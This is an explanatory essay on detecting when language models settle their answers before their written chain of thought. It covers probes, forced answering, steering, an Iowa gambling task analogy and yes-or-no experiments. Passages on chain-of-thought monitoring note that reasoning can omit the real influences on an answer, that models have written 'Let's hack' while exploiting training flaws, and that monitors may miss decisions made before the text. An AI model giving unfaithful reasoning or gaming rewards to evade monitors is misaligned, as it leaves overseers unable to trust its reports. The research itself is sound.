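# Detecting decisions a language model has reached before its stated reasoning

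## The question and the tools for studying it

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, often write out their reasoning before they answer a question. Researchers call this text the chain of thought. The answer may already be fixed inside the model before the first sentence of reasoning appears, even though the text appears to show how the model reached it. Researchers study when this happens, mostly by examining the numbers a model computes while it runs.

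Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, asked several models whether short sentences contain anachronisms. In one sentence, a man called Ralph talks into his iPhone during the Allied bombardment of Iwo Jima. A model might write that the bombardment took place in 1945, that Apple released the first iPhone in 2007, and that the answer is therefore yes. The answer is right and the reasoning supports it, but the text doesn't show when the answer became fixed. The model may have needed to write both dates before it could compare them. Or seeing "iPhone" so close to "Iwo Jima" may have been enough, and the model then wrote the dates as a justification that could not have changed the answer.

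### How a model produces text

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a sequence of tokens, it computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. It picks one, appends it to the sequence and runs again. Each run is called a forward pass, so a reply of two hundred tokens takes two hundred forward passes.

Nearly all leading models are transformers. A transformer is a stack of layers, and for each token it carries a vector (a list of numbers) up through the stack. Every layer adds two things to that vector: the output of an attention component, which brings in information from other tokens, and the output of a feed-forward component, which works on the token's own vector. *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (2024) gives the update at layer *l* as

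h(*l*) = h(*l* − 1) + a(*l*) + f(*l*)

where h is the running vector, a the attention output and f the feed-forward output. The running vector is the residual stream, a name that the review credits to Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*. An activation is the vector at one layer for one token. After the top layer, the model converts the activation at the last token into probabilities for the next one.

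Attention runs only backwards, so a token's vector cannot draw on later tokens. The last token is therefore the only position with access to the whole input, as *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) notes. This makes the final token of the prompt the first place to look for an answer the model has reached before it writes out its reasoning.

Within a forward pass, information moves only from earlier layers to later ones. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) explain in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* that a result from a late layer can therefore reach the early layers again only if the model writes it out as a token and reads that token on the next pass. A long enough chain of dependent steps must go through the text. Noticing that an iPhone doesn't belong in 1945 probably takes few steps, which may fit into the layers that process the prompt,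 but a long calculation will not fit. Whether an early decision is possible thus depends on the question as well as the model.

How the model came to write its reasoning also matters. An instruction-tuned model is trained to follow requests, and it writes a chain of thought when the prompt asks for one, for instance with "Let's think step by step". Korbak and colleagues point out that this text faces the same pressure to look helpful and harmless as the model's other output. A reasoning model is trained further by reinforcement learning, in which it writes a long chain of thought and is rewarded for its final answer. The reward shapes the reasoning only through the reasoning's effect on the answer. This is some reason to expect a reasoning model's text to contribute more to its answer than an instruction-tuned model's does, although the reward does not rule out text that contributes nothing.

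### Probes, forced answers and steering

A probe is a small classifier that predicts something from activations, in this case the model's final answer. A linear probe does so with a single direction in the space of activations. Cox and colleagues find theirs by a difference of means. They run a model on 500 questions, record the activation at the last token before the reasoning (the colon after "Let's think step by step"), and let the model finish. They then average the activations from the questions that the model went on to answer "yes", do the same for "no", and subtract:

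w = μ(yes) − μ(no)

The vector w points from the typical "no" activation towards the typical "yes" activation. A new question with activation x gets as its score the cosine of the angle between x and w:

cos(x, w) = (x · w) / (|x| |w|)

Real activations contain thousands of numbers, but two are enough to show the arithmetic. If μ(yes) = (3, 1) and μ(no) = (1, 2), then w = (2, −1). If the Iwo Jima question produces the activation (4, 1), its score is 7 / (√17 × √5), or about 0.76. A question with the activation (1, 3) scores −1 / (√10 × √5), or about −0.14. The labels are the model's own final answers, right or wrong, so the probe predicts what the model will answer. On questions the model nearly always gets right, this is hard to distinguish from predicting the truth.

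The usual measure of a probe is its AUC (area under the curve), which is the chance that a random positive example scores above a random negative one. For example, among five questions that were not used to build the probe, the three that the model went on to answer "yes" score 0.76, 0.52 and 0.10, and the two that it answered "no" score 0.31 and −0.14. The "yes" question scores higher in five of the six possible pairs of a "yes" with a "no", all except 0.10 against 0.31, so the AUC is 5/6, or 0.83. A probe that guesses gets 0.5 and a perfect one gets 1. The AUC depends only on the ranking, so an AUC of 0.83 does not mean that the probe gets 83% of the answers right.

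If a probe can recover an answer from activations, the answer is decodable, whether or not the model makes any use of the information. (For long chains of thought some researchers prefer attention probes, which pool the activations of many tokens.)

Forced answering needs no access to activations. The experimenter cuts the reasoning short and makes the model answer at once. For the Iwo Jima question, one would demand an answer before any reasoning, then after the sentence about 1945, then after the sentence about 2007, and find the point from which the forced answer matches the final one. Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Theater*, also convert the model's scores for the answer options at the cut into probabilities, which show how strongly it favors each one. Boppana and colleagues note that processing the words that demand the answer gives the model a few extra forward passes.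 A forced answer that matches the final one may therefore be one that the model worked out only after being asked.

Steering changes the activations. The experimenter adds a multiple of a chosen vector while the model runs:

x′ = x + αw

If w is the probe direction, a positive α pushes the model towards "yes" and a negative α towards "no". Cox and colleagues make this change at one layer, for every token after the prompt. If a negative α leads the model to conclude that Ralph's iPhone is not an anachronism, this suggests that w influences the answer. But any large enough push can disrupt a model's reasoning, and a model that can only guess at a yes-or-no question will change its answer about half the time. Cox and colleagues therefore repeat the experiment with random vectors of the same length at right angles to w. The evidence for w's influence is stronger the more answers it flips compared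 with those random vectors.

### Four claims about an early answer

Someone who writes that a model "had already decided" may mean any of these:

- The answer is decodable: a probe can recover it from the activations at that point.
- The answer is decodable before the text reveals it.
- The computation so far suffices to produce the answer: if the model had to stop there, it would give the same one.
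- The decoded signal causes the answer: change the signal, and the answer changes.

Han, Kim and Jeon (2026) complain in *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* that researchers commonly treat a successful answer probe as evidence of a decision, although surveys of probing have long distinguished decodability from causal relevance. It is easy to invent cases where one claim in the list is true and the next is false.

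Suppose the probe decodes the "yes" from the activation just after the model has written that nobody had an iPhone in 1945. Anybody who had read that sentence could also infer the answer. How much earlier the answer can be decoded from the activations than inferred from the text depends on how carefully one reads the text. Psychologists faced the same problem in a dispute over whether players of a card game make good choices before they know why.

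Suppose a model tends to lose track in long logic puzzles and to answer "no" when it does. At the end of the prompt, before any reasoning, the probe can detect the puzzle's length and from that alone predict the final "no" better than chance. If we force the model to answer at that point, it says "yes" and "no" equally often, because it has not worked out an answer yet. The probe can therefore predict the final answer before the model has done enough computation to produce it.

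Or suppose every anachronism in a set of questions happens to be a modern gadget. The model compares the periods before it writes a word, and it gives the right answer when forced to answer immediately. The probe, however, predicts every answer perfectly by reading a direction that represents gadgets. Adding or subtracting that direction changes none of the answers, because the model's comparison of periods does not depend on it. Here the computation before writing is enough to produce the answer, but the signal that the probe decodes plays no part in it.

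A successful steering experiment can also mislead, because a strong push towards "no" might change the answer even if the model had not settled on one beforehand. Flipped answers are therefore weak evidence of a pre-committed answer (Cox and colleagues' term for a final answer fixed before the chain of thought begins) unless there is also evidence that the model had already settled on an answer.

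### Why researchers suspected early decisions

The first grounds for suspicion came from experiments that used only prompts and the model's written output. In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Turpin, Michael and colleagues (2023) put worked examples into the prompt that biased the model towards a particular answer. According to the summary in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lanham, Chen and colleagues, 2023), the final answers followed the bias, but the chain of thought gave a different explanation and did not mention the biasing examples. The written reasons therefore cannot have been the whole cause of the answer. The experiment is less informative about when the model settled on its answer, because the bias could have acted at any point during the writing.

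Lanham and colleagues directly studied when a model reaches its conclusion. They call reasoning post-hoc if the model generates it after the conclusion is established, and they looked for it by forced answering in an assistant model with 175 billion parameters (the numbers set during training). For each question in eight multiple-choice tests, they sampled 100 chains of thought, most of them three to six sentences long. They cut each chain short after each sentence in turn and counted how often the model gave the same answer as it did with the full chain.

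The chain of thought changed the answer more than 60% of the time on AQuA, a set of algebra word problems, but less than 10% of the time on three tests of school science. Much of this difference comes from how easy the questions were. On the easiest science test, the model scored 96% both with and without reasoning, and two sets of answers that are each 96% right must agree on at least 92% of the questions. But ease does not explain all of the difference. On LogiQA, a test of logical reasoning, the chain of thought raised accuracy by only about one percentage point, yet the answers depended on it more than they did on any other test except AQuA.

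Lanham and colleagues checked the result by inserting a mistake into one sentence of the reasoning and letting the model continue from there. This ranked the tests in nearly the same order as before. They also replaced the whole chain of thought with rows of dots. Accuracy was no better than when the model answered directly, so extra room to compute did not by itself make reasoning useful. Rewording the reasoning hardly affected accuracy, which is evidence against a code hidden in the phrasing.

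How often reasoning changed the answer also depended on the model's size. On seven of the eight tests, it did so more often for a model with 13 billion parameters than for the one with 175 billion. On specially made addition problems, answers changed less often when the model was larger or the sums were easier. This fits the argument from the architecture that the more a model can do within its layers, the less it needs to write down.

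All of this evidence concerns whether the computation so far suffices to produce the answer. It shows that these models could often have answered earlier, but not whether the answer was present in the activations or which signal produced it. Lanham and colleagues say a key limitation of their work is that they had no separate way to observe the model's internal reasoning. The models are also several generations old, and none was a reasoning model in the current sense.

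The question has since become practical because developers now use the chain of thought to supervise AI systems. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), a study from the UK government's AI Security Institute, describes it as common for a second language model to review an AI agent's actions, its chain of thought, or both. A second model that reads the chain of thought, called a text monitor, can catch a good deal. For example, Korbak and colleagues cite models that wrote "Let's hack" while exploiting flaws in their training. But if the decision comes before the text, the monitor may detect it late, or may find only a respectable reason that had nothing to do with the decision. Boppana and colleagues warn of this lag between a model's internal decision and what a monitor can infer from its text.

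Tasks that need long reasoning offer some protection, since part of that reasoning has to pass through the text. Korbak and colleagues caution that the visible part may be the harmless part. The protection may also be shrinking. In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, a study from OpenAI, Wang, Low and colleagues (2026) found that the better a model predicts text after its initial training, the better it reasons without writing anything down. They expect more intelligent models to be harder to monitor through their chains of thought. Taylor and colleagues, who test leading models before release, report that many of the properties that make monitoring work are already weakening, some faster than they had expected.

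## The Iowa gambling task and what players knew when they chose well

In a card game called the Iowa gambling task, players gradually come to prefer the better decks. Psychologists disagree about whether this happens before players can say which decks are better. To find out, researchers compared what players chose, what they said they knew, and how much they sweated just before choosing. Many experiments on language models similarly compare the final answer, the written reasoning, and a signal in the model's activations.

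### The game and the 1997 experiment

Antoine Bechara, Antonio Damasio and colleagues at the University of Iowa devised the game to study neurological patients who make poor decisions in daily life. Bechara, Damasio and colleagues (2005), in *The Iowa Gambling Task and the somatic marker hypothesis*, describe the rules. A player gets $2,000 in play money and four decks of cards, and tries to win as much as possible. Every card pays something, and some cards also carry a loss. *Reanalyzing the Maia and McClelland (2004) Empirical Data* (2022) lists the payoffs card by card. The first ten cards of each deck come to this:

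| Deck | Win on every card | Losses in the first ten cards | Net over ten cards |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $100 | $150, $300, $200, $250 and $350 | −$250 |
| B | $100 | one loss of $1,250 | −$250 |
| C | $50 | five losses of $50 | +$250 |
| D | $50 | one loss of $250 | +$250 |

The game ends after 100 cards, though players do not know this in advance. In the long run, decks A and B are bad and C and D are good, but the bad decks look better at first. Deck B's first loss comes on the ninth card, so a player who draws eight cards from B has won $800, compared with $400 for eight cards from D.

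In *Deciding advantageously before knowing the advantageous strategy* (1997), Bechara, Damasio and colleagues gave the game to healthy people and to patients with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, a region low in the middle of the frontal lobes. They recorded skin conductance, which rises when a person sweats, as an index of emotion. They were mainly interested in the anticipatory response, the rise in the five seconds before a player picks a card.

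The team stopped the game after 20 cards, and then after every ten, and asked players to say whatever they knew about how the game worked and then to describe how they felt about it. The team sorted the answers into periods. In the pre-hunch period, which began at about card 10, players had lost some money but said they had no idea what was happening. From about card 50 they had a hunch. They liked or disliked certain decks and guessed that A and B were riskier. From about card 80 most reached the conceptual period, in which they could say which decks were good and why.

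The team reported that healthy players began to prefer the good decks, and to sweat before drawing from the bad ones, during the pre-hunch period. *Study: Intuition Crucial In Making Sensible Decisions* (The Seattle Times, 1997) reports that three of the ten healthy players never reached the conceptual period but still chose well. The patients never developed this anticipatory response, and several worked out which decks were bad but kept choosing from them. The team concluded that in healthy people "nonconscious biases guide behavior before conscious knowledge does".

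This conclusion supported a broader theory, the somatic marker hypothesis, which Damasio had developed to explain why patients with this kind of brain damage made disastrous personal decisions although their intellect was largely intact. As Dunn, Dalgleish and Lawrence (2006) summarize the hypothesis, emotional signals from the body help regulate decisions under uncertainty. On this view, past losses from deck A leave an emotional reaction that acts as an alarm when the player next considers that deck, whether or not the player notices it.

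The evidence for the most famous part of the claim, that players chose well before they had even a hunch, was weak from the start. Newell and Shanks (2014) point out in *Unconscious influences on decision making* that healthy players' preference for the good decks was not statistically significant in the pre-hunch period. It became significant only in the hunch period, when players already had some knowledge that could guide them. Two later studies that repeated the original questions found no pre-hunch preference.

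### A more detailed questionnaire

Maia and McClelland (2004), in *A reexamination of the evidence for the somatic marker hypothesis*, suspected that the two open-ended questions had missed much of what the players knew. A vague question may not prompt people to recall everything relevant. People may also keep quiet about ideas they still consider tentative, and some talk less than others. They gave 20 students the original questions and another 20 a structured questionnaire, at the same points in the game.

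The questionnaire asked players to rate each deck on a numerical scale and explain the rating. It asked what they would expect to win or lose on each deck overall, how much the deck paid, how often it carried a loss and how large the average loss was. Finally, players named the deck they would choose if they had to stay with one for the rest of the game. Maia and McClelland counted knowledge as conscious if a player could report it, and they distinguished three levels:

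- Level 0: the player has no conscious knowledge that favors one of the two best decks.
- Level 1: the player consciously prefers one of the two best decks but knows nothing about the decks' outcomes that could justify the preference.
- Level 2: the player has the preference and also knows enough about the outcomes to justify it.

These levels correspond closely to the pre-hunch, hunch and conceptual periods.

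One test for level 2 combines a player's separate estimates into a "calculated net", the average result per card that those estimates imply:

calculated net = win per card − (losses in ten cards / 10) × average loss

For deck B, a player with accurate figures would report a win of $100, one loss in ten cards and an average loss of $1,250, which gives a net result of 100 − (1/10) × 1,250 = −$25 per card. Deck D gives 50 − (1/10) × 250 = +$25, so this player knows enough to prefer D. A player who remembers deck B's loss as only $700 gets +$30 for B and would rank it above D. Since one poor estimate can reverse the ranking, Maia and McClelland also used the players' direct estimates of each deck's net result. They did not assume that players do this arithmetic during the game, and players may come up with the figures only when asked.

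Maia and McClelland also changed the definition of a good choice. The order of the cards was fixed, and decks A and B had paid more early in the game. Because players could judge the decks only from their own experience, Maia and McClelland calculated each deck's average net result so far, for each player at each draw. They called a choice advantageous if it came from one of the two decks with the highest averages. By this definition, a player who has drawn eight cards from deck B without a loss chooses well by drawing a ninth, which was a bad choice under the original definition.

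At every interruption, most players who filled in the questionnaire showed on every measure that they knew which decks were best. Newell and Shanks report that at the first interruption, after 20 cards, 80% gave one of the best decks their highest rating and 85% named one as the deck they would stay with. Players identified the best decks more reliably in their reports than in their choices. Nearly everyone who chose well at a given point could say which deck was better, and most could give figures to support it.

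Maia and McClelland examined the few exceptions one by one. Player 41 chose at random for most of the game, so some of his good choices were luck. Player 36 chose well at three interruptions where the figures she gave favored the wrong decks, but her verbal explanation included a good enough reason for her choice.

The students who answered the original questions reproduced the significant results, and their hunches began at about the same point in the game as in 1997. Similar players at the same stage therefore seemed ignorant or well informed depending on how the experimenter questioned them.

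It is harder to say how much earlier the questionnaire detected knowledge than the open questions did, but the lead was smaller than 30 cards. Newell and Shanks contrast awareness by card 20 in the 2004 study with hunches at about card 50 in the original one, but these figures refer to knowledge of different things. At card 20, A and B may well be the best decks in a player's experience, whereas a hunch in the 1997 experiment meant suspecting that A and B were worse. Maia and McClelland (2005) warned against this kind of direct comparison and reanalyzed their results using the original definition. By card 50, at least 80% of their players knew on every measure that C and D were the good decks, which still supports their case.

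When players first count as knowing which decks are good also depends on whether that knowledge has to last. Fernie and Tunney (2013), in *Learning on the IGT follows emergence of knowledge*, gave the questionnaire to 16 players. All of them rated one of the best decks highest at some point, and on average they had done so by card 22. When Fernie and Tunney required players to keep rating one of the best decks highest from then on, 20% never met the criterion, and the average for the rest rose to card 39.

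Even the claim that players learn to choose well needs qualifying. In Maia and McClelland's study, players who answered the open questions drew about 59 of their 100 cards from the good decks, and those who filled in the questionnaire drew about 64. *Reanalyzing the Maia and McClelland (2004) Empirical Data* reports that the open-question group took 27 cards on average from deck B and only 14 from deck A, although both decks lose the same amount in the long run. These players seem to have avoided frequent losses more than large ones.

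### What the sweating and the patients show

A player may know enough to justify a choice without that knowledge having caused it. Maia and McClelland acknowledged this and listed several explanations that would fit their results. Conscious knowledge may guide the choice. A single store of information may feed the choice and the report separately, so that the player chooses without using conscious knowledge. Or two partly separate mechanisms may produce the choice and the report, as Bechara and colleagues had proposed. In *Is knowing always feeling?*, a commentary on the study, Sanfey and Cohen (2004) also stress that showing conscious knowledge could influence the choice does not show that it is the only influence, or even the main one.

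In their 2005 reply, Bechara and colleagues accepted that the questionnaire undermined the traditional method of simply asking people what they know, but denied that this damaged the somatic marker hypothesis. In their view, the hypothesis concerns whether a conscious or unconscious emotional signal is present, not whether the player also knows the facts.

Bechara and colleagues' best evidence came from the patients, some of whom knew which decks were bad and chose them anyway. Maia and McClelland had suggested that healthy players might sweat because they know a deck is bad. Bechara and colleagues asked why, in that case, patients with the same knowledge did not sweat. They also noted that healthy players sometimes knew which deck was better and drew from another, which they took as evidence that knowledge does not guarantee a good decision.

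In their rejoinder, Maia and McClelland explained the lapses more simply. Players who are still unsure about the decks have a good reason to try the others now and then, because they learn from it.

They suggested that the patients had trouble with reversal learning, the ability to change a habit when a choice that used to pay stops paying. The original card order rewards people for drawing from A and B and then punishes them for continuing. Fellows and Farah had tested this idea by shuffling the cards so that the bad decks no longer started well, and patients with the same kind of damage then played about as well as healthy people. If the patients' problem were a missing emotional signal about bad decks, they should have struggled with the shuffled game too.

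Bechara and colleagues had already replied to the point about reversal by arguing that giving up a habit requires a stop signal, which they regard as emotional. Maia and McClelland answered that the damaged region connects directly to the striatum, a deeper structure that helps select actions, and that damage to the striatum also impairs reversal learning. The brain could therefore redirect a choice without any signal passing through the body. The patients might lack the sweating response because their injuries cover many small areas, some of which control sweating and others choice. Maia and McClelland claimed only that the evidence did not require the hypothesis, not that they had refuted it.

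The patients show that a person can know and report the better choice without making it. The missing bodily signal may not be why they failed to make it, because a brain injury can impair many functions at once.

It is also unclear what the sweating represents. In the original game, the bad decks have both the worse average payoff and the larger swings. Maia and McClelland cite an experiment by Tomb and colleagues, who altered the payoffs so that the good decks had the larger swings. Players then sweated more before drawing from the good decks, but still preferred them. The sweating apparently followed the size of a deck's swings rather than its average payoff. Damasio's team replied that the response might reflect attraction to the good decks in the altered game and alarm at the bad decks in the original. But if the same response can mean either, the player needs some other information to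 decide whether to take the card.

The timing does not suggest that sweating caused the good choices either. Newell and Shanks cite one study in which players preferred the good decks from about card 40 but sweated differently before good and bad decks only from about card 80. In another study, the difference in sweating came first, at about card 30, but players could report which decks were better by the time they began to prefer them.

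Fernie and Tunney combined the 2004 questionnaire with skin conductance recordings to test whether knowledge or the bodily signal came first. Their players acquired usable knowledge after about 40 cards, but anticipatory sweating did not differ between good and bad decks before or after that point. The experiment therefore could not show when the signal arises, although it did show that people can learn the game without a measurable one.

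### How to measure what somebody knows

Newell and Shanks drew general lessons from this and similar disputes. They set out four criteria for a measure of awareness:

- Reliability: factors that have no effect on the behavior, such as a wish to please the experimenter, should have no effect on the measure.
- Relevance: the measure should target only information that bears on the behavior.
- Immediacy: the experimenter should take the measure during the behavior or as soon as possible afterwards, before people forget.
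- Sensitivity: people should have the best conditions for retrieving what they know, for example the same cues they had when they acted.

In Newell and Shanks's view, the 2004 questionnaire meets all four criteria, while the open questions of 1997 were not reliable or sensitive enough.

Relevance is the least obvious of the four, and Newell and Shanks illustrate it with an older experiment by Nisbett and Wilson. People chose among identical products, such as four pairs of stockings laid out in a row. They tended to pick the one furthest to the right, explained the choice by its quality, and denied that position had mattered. They may still have known their own reasons. If they inspected the stockings from left to right and switched to each new pair when it seemed no worse than the last, they were comparing quality, and position mattered only because it set the order of the comparisons. Asking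 them about position would then be asking about a remote cause, when they had reported the immediate one.

McLaren, Dunn and colleagues (2014) objected to immediacy in *Why decision making may not require awareness*. Repeated questions during a task may lead people to think it through consciously when they would otherwise have relied on something else. Equal scores with and without the questions do not rule this out, since different strategies can produce the same score.

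Betting experiments give this objection some support. In a version of the game by Persaud and colleagues, which Newell and Shanks describe, players bet either £10 or £20 on each card they drew. People who know they have chosen well should bet more. Koch, in *Betting on Consciousness*, recommends this method as subtler than asking people to examine their own awareness, because that examination may disturb the awareness being measured. Players reliably chose the good decks by about card 40 but did not bet accordingly until about card 70. Persaud and colleagues concluded that the early choices were unconscious.

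Newell and Shanks are not persuaded, because a player who dislikes losing may bet low on a choice they know is good. They report that bets matched choices very closely in an experiment that avoided this problem.

Fernie and Tunney point out that in the betting experiment, players who answered Maia and McClelland's detailed questions began to bet well earlier than players who answered the open ones, but both groups began to choose well at the same time. The detailed questions may have made players more confident, or may have given them knowledge they would otherwise have lacked. Either way, the questionnaire may produce some of the awareness it detects, and the extra awareness did not improve players' choices.

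McLaren and colleagues also cite a direct counterexample, *Listening to your heart* (Dunn, Galton and colleagues, 2010). Using Maia and McClelland's strict standard for awareness, Dunn and colleagues found that players learned a modified version of the game before they could say what they had learned. McLaren and colleagues, who include Dunn, concede that the sample may have been too small.

Shanks and Newell, in *The Primacy of Conscious Decision Making*, reply that the players who answered the questionnaire showed awareness above chance, much as in the 2004 study. This is only a partial answer, because players could show above-chance awareness over the whole game even if they became aware only after they began choosing well. In a separate group, Dunn and colleagues found that bodily responses were related to choices only in people who could track their heartbeat accurately. Shanks and Newell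 take this to favor conscious processes, since people can report how they perceive their heartbeat.

In *The Problem of the Null in the Verification of Unconscious Cognition*, Uhlmann objects more generally that researchers usually infer a lack of awareness from a test that found none. A skeptic can always reply that the test was not sensitive enough, no matter how many tests fail. Uhlmann wants equally demanding standards of proof for conscious and unconscious influences. Maia and McClelland's position was strong partly because their questionnaire found knowledge that the open questions had missed, so they did not have to rely on a failed test.

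### Questions for experiments on models

A language model's final answer corresponds to the card a player chooses, its chain of thought to the player's report, and a probe's output to the skin conductance reading. The dispute over the card game can help researchers decide what to ask when they find a decision in the model's activations before it appears in the text.

Suppose a probe can predict the answer after the second sentence of reasoning, but a text monitor can do so only after the sixth. The monitor may not be sensitive enough to detect what the text already reveals, just as the open questions made the players seem more ignorant than they were. A researcher can check by improving the monitor, for instance by giving it the possible answers and having it output a probability instead of a verdict. The probe has usually been trained on hundreds of labeled examples, so it would be fair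 to give the monitor some too. A researcher could also question the model directly, as Maia and McClelland questioned their players.

Two measures can be compared only if they concern the same thing at the same moment. Maia and McClelland therefore had to define good decks in the same way for choices and reports. Likewise, if a probe predicts a model's final answer, right or wrong, and a monitor judges whether the reasoning is sound, a difference in timing between them means little. Researchers must also decide whether to date a decision from when the answer can first be detected or from when it stops changing. For Fernie and Tunney's players, those two points were 17 cards apart.

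Two measures of the same decision may also differ in how weak a preference they can detect. Shanks and Newell discuss a brain-scanning study in which people pressed a left or a right button whenever they liked. Several seconds before people felt they had decided, activity in two brain regions predicted which button they would press. Shanks and Newell suggest that the decision may have built up gradually and consciously. People might say they had decided when their preference reached 70 to 30, whereas the scanner could detect the first shift away from 50 to 50. A probe with an AUC of 0.6 at the end of a prompt may likewise have detected a slight preference that the reasoning could still reverse.

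Researchers in the card game dispute could not directly change a player's emotional signal to see whether it drove the choice, so they had to rely on timing, altered decks and brain injuries. Steering makes this direct test possible in a language model, though strong steering may disturb several things at once, as a brain injury may.

With a model, an experimenter can also pause a copy partway through its reasoning and question it while the original continues, so the questions cannot change the original's strategy. They can still change the copy, which may work out an answer only when forced to give one, much as the players may have worked out their estimates only when asked.

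The comparison between a chain of thought and a player's report is seriously limited, because a chain of thought is part of the computation that produces the answer, while the questionnaire was largely separate from the game. Players who answered only the two open questions did about as well as those who filled in the long form, and anyone could play without answering questions. When Lanham and colleagues removed the chain of thought, most answers to algebra word problems changed.

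This affects how to read both what the text says and what it omits. The model wrote the text while working toward an answer, and nobody asked it to list everything that influenced it. In Turpin and colleagues' experiments, for example, the chain of thought did not mention the biasing examples in the prompt. As with the stockings, the bias may have made certain arguments seem stronger, and the text may then have reported those arguments correctly.

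When a model writes "so the answer is yes", it may be reporting a conclusion it had already reached, or writing the sentence may be the step that settles the answer. Finding an earlier signal in the activations does not show which, because the signal may be a leaning that becomes a decision only through the writing. To tell them apart, the experimenter has to change either the sentence or the earlier signal while holding the other fixed, and see which change alters the answer.

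## Predicting a yes-or-no answer before reasoning begins

Cox and colleagues ran the same three experiments on four sets of yes-or-no questions, one of which includes the question about Ralph's iPhone. They trained a probe to predict the model's final answer just before its reasoning began, altered the written reasoning to see whether the answer changed, and steered the model towards the opposite answer.

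### The questions and the probe

The five models are small and instruction-tuned: Google's Gemma 2 with 2 or 9 billion parameters, and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 with 1.5, 3 or 7 billion. They answered questions of four kinds:

- Anachronisms: does a sentence about a historical event contain something from the wrong period?
- Logical deduction: given clues about the order of three things, such as books on a shelf, does a statement about the order hold?
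- Social chemistry: is an action, such as "keeping things clean", appropriate?
- Sports understanding: is a sentence such as "Kylian Mbappe went in studs up" plausible? (It is, since Mbappe plays soccer and the phrase describes a soccer tackle.)

Each prompt contained four worked examples with reasoning, followed by the question. "Yes" and "no" were randomly assigned to options A and B, so a probe can't separate "yes" from "no" by detecting that the model prefers the letter A.

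Cox and colleagues built a probe at every layer, tested each one on 500 new questions, and reported results for the layer with the highest AUC. Because they chose that layer using the test questions, the reported AUCs are slightly too high. Each cell in the table below gives the AUC, followed in brackets by how many percentage points the reasoning added to the model's accuracy.

| Model | Anachronisms | Logical deduction | Social chemistry | Sports |
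|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.997 (+4.1) | 0.688 (−0.2) | 0.996 (+2.6) | 0.924 (+9.2) |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.999 (+0.4) | 0.878 (+24.2) | 0.996 (−1.2) | 0.956 (+11.2) |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 0.988 (−10.4) | 0.707 (+3.4) | 0.993 (−0.4) | 0.808 (+7.8) |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 0.996 (0.0) | 0.690 (+10.8) | 0.998 (−1.4) | 0.903 (+11.2) |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 1.000 (+11.8) | 0.778 (+10.2) | 0.998 (−0.6) | 0.961 (+7.4) |

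The AUC is above 0.9 in 14 of the 20 combinations of model and task. The exceptions are all five models on logical deduction and the smallest Qwen model on sports.

These probes predict the model's answer even when that answer is wrong. The smallest Qwen model got only 67% of the anachronism questions right after reasoning. A probe that detected only whether the sentence contained an anachronism would have disagreed with the model on about a third of the questions, and its AUC would have been around 0.67 if the errors fell evenly on both answers. The actual AUC was 0.988.

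Cox and colleagues expected probes to be weak on logical deduction, because a model that works out its answer in the text has no answer to decode beforehand. They note that probes are generally weaker on tasks where reasoning helps more. Similarly, Kudo, Aoki and colleagues (2024) found in *LLMs Faithfully and Iteratively Compute Answers During CoT* that the models they studied had not derived the answers to multi-step arithmetic problems by the end of the prompt, and computed the intermediate and final results while writing.

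The table supports this explanation only loosely. Averaged over the five models, reasoning added 9.7 points on logical deduction and 9.4 on sports, yet the AUC was 0.75 on logical deduction and 0.91 on sports. Within logical deduction, the pattern reverses. Gemma 2 9B gained the most from reasoning and had the strongest probe. Gemma 2 2B had the weakest probe and scored a poor 62% with or without reasoning. Perhaps its answers varied from one attempt to the next, in which case even an ideal probe would have done poorly.

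### A limit on every probe placed before the reasoning

Cox and colleagues sampled all their answers at a temperature of 0.7, so the model chose each token partly at random. If they had run the same prompt ten times, the model could have written different chains of thought and reached different answers. But the activation at the colon would have been the same in every run, because the model makes its first random choice after the colon. A probe there would therefore make the same prediction every time.

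Suppose a prompt leads to "yes" in a share *p* of its runs. A probe that always predicts the more common answer is right in a share

max(*p*, 1 − *p*)

of them, and no method of reading the activations at that point can do better. If *p* is 0.7, the limit is 70%. Predicting "yes" at random in 70% of runs would do worse, since it would be right only 0.7² + 0.3² = 58% of the time. Over a set of prompts, the limit is the average of these maximums. If half the prompts always give the same answer and the other half split 70 to 30, no probe can exceed 85%.

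The AUC has a similar limit. Suppose half the prompts lead to "yes" with probability *p* and the other half lead to "no" with the same probability, and that the probe tells the two groups apart perfectly. A random "yes" run comes from the first group with probability *p*, and so does a random "no" run with probability 1 − *p*. The "yes" run scores higher with probability *p*², and the two runs tie with probability 2*p*(1 − *p*). Since a tie counts as half a win, the highest possible AUC is

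*p*² + *p*(1 − *p*) = *p*

If a model's answers split 70 to 30 on every prompt, even a perfect probe has an AUC of 0.70. Probes on three of the five models scored about that on logical deduction. They may have detected a weak tendency perfectly or a settled answer badly, and finding out which would require sampling each question several times.

A very high AUC shows that chance had little influence on the model's answers. The anachronism probes could not have reached 0.99 unless repeated runs of the same prompt nearly always gave the same answer.

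Mixed outcomes are common on other tasks. In *Predicting Future Behaviors in Reasoning Models Enables Better Steering*, Kortukov, Komorowski and colleagues (2026) sampled ten responses per prompt from four reasoning models to test behaviors such as refusing a request or siding with a user who is in the wrong. Depending on the model and the behavior, between 23% and 88% of prompts produced both outcomes. The true shares are probably higher, because a prompt that splits 90 to 10 still gives ten identical outcomes about 35% of the time.

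In one example, the model was 70% likely to comply with a request after a first sentence that began with "Okay", but only 40% likely after one that began with "Alright". A probe could in principle tell the two cases apart if placed after that sentence, but not if placed at the end of the prompt. However, each percentage comes from only ten continuations, so the difference could easily be chance.

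Ten matching responses to a prompt show that the prompt determines the answer, but the model may still have to write out the steps to reach it. For example, a model that correctly multiplies two long numbers step by step will get the same product all ten times, although it could not have given that product at the start. Kortukov and colleagues therefore go too far when they say that a model whose ten responses all agree has effectively decided before it reasons.

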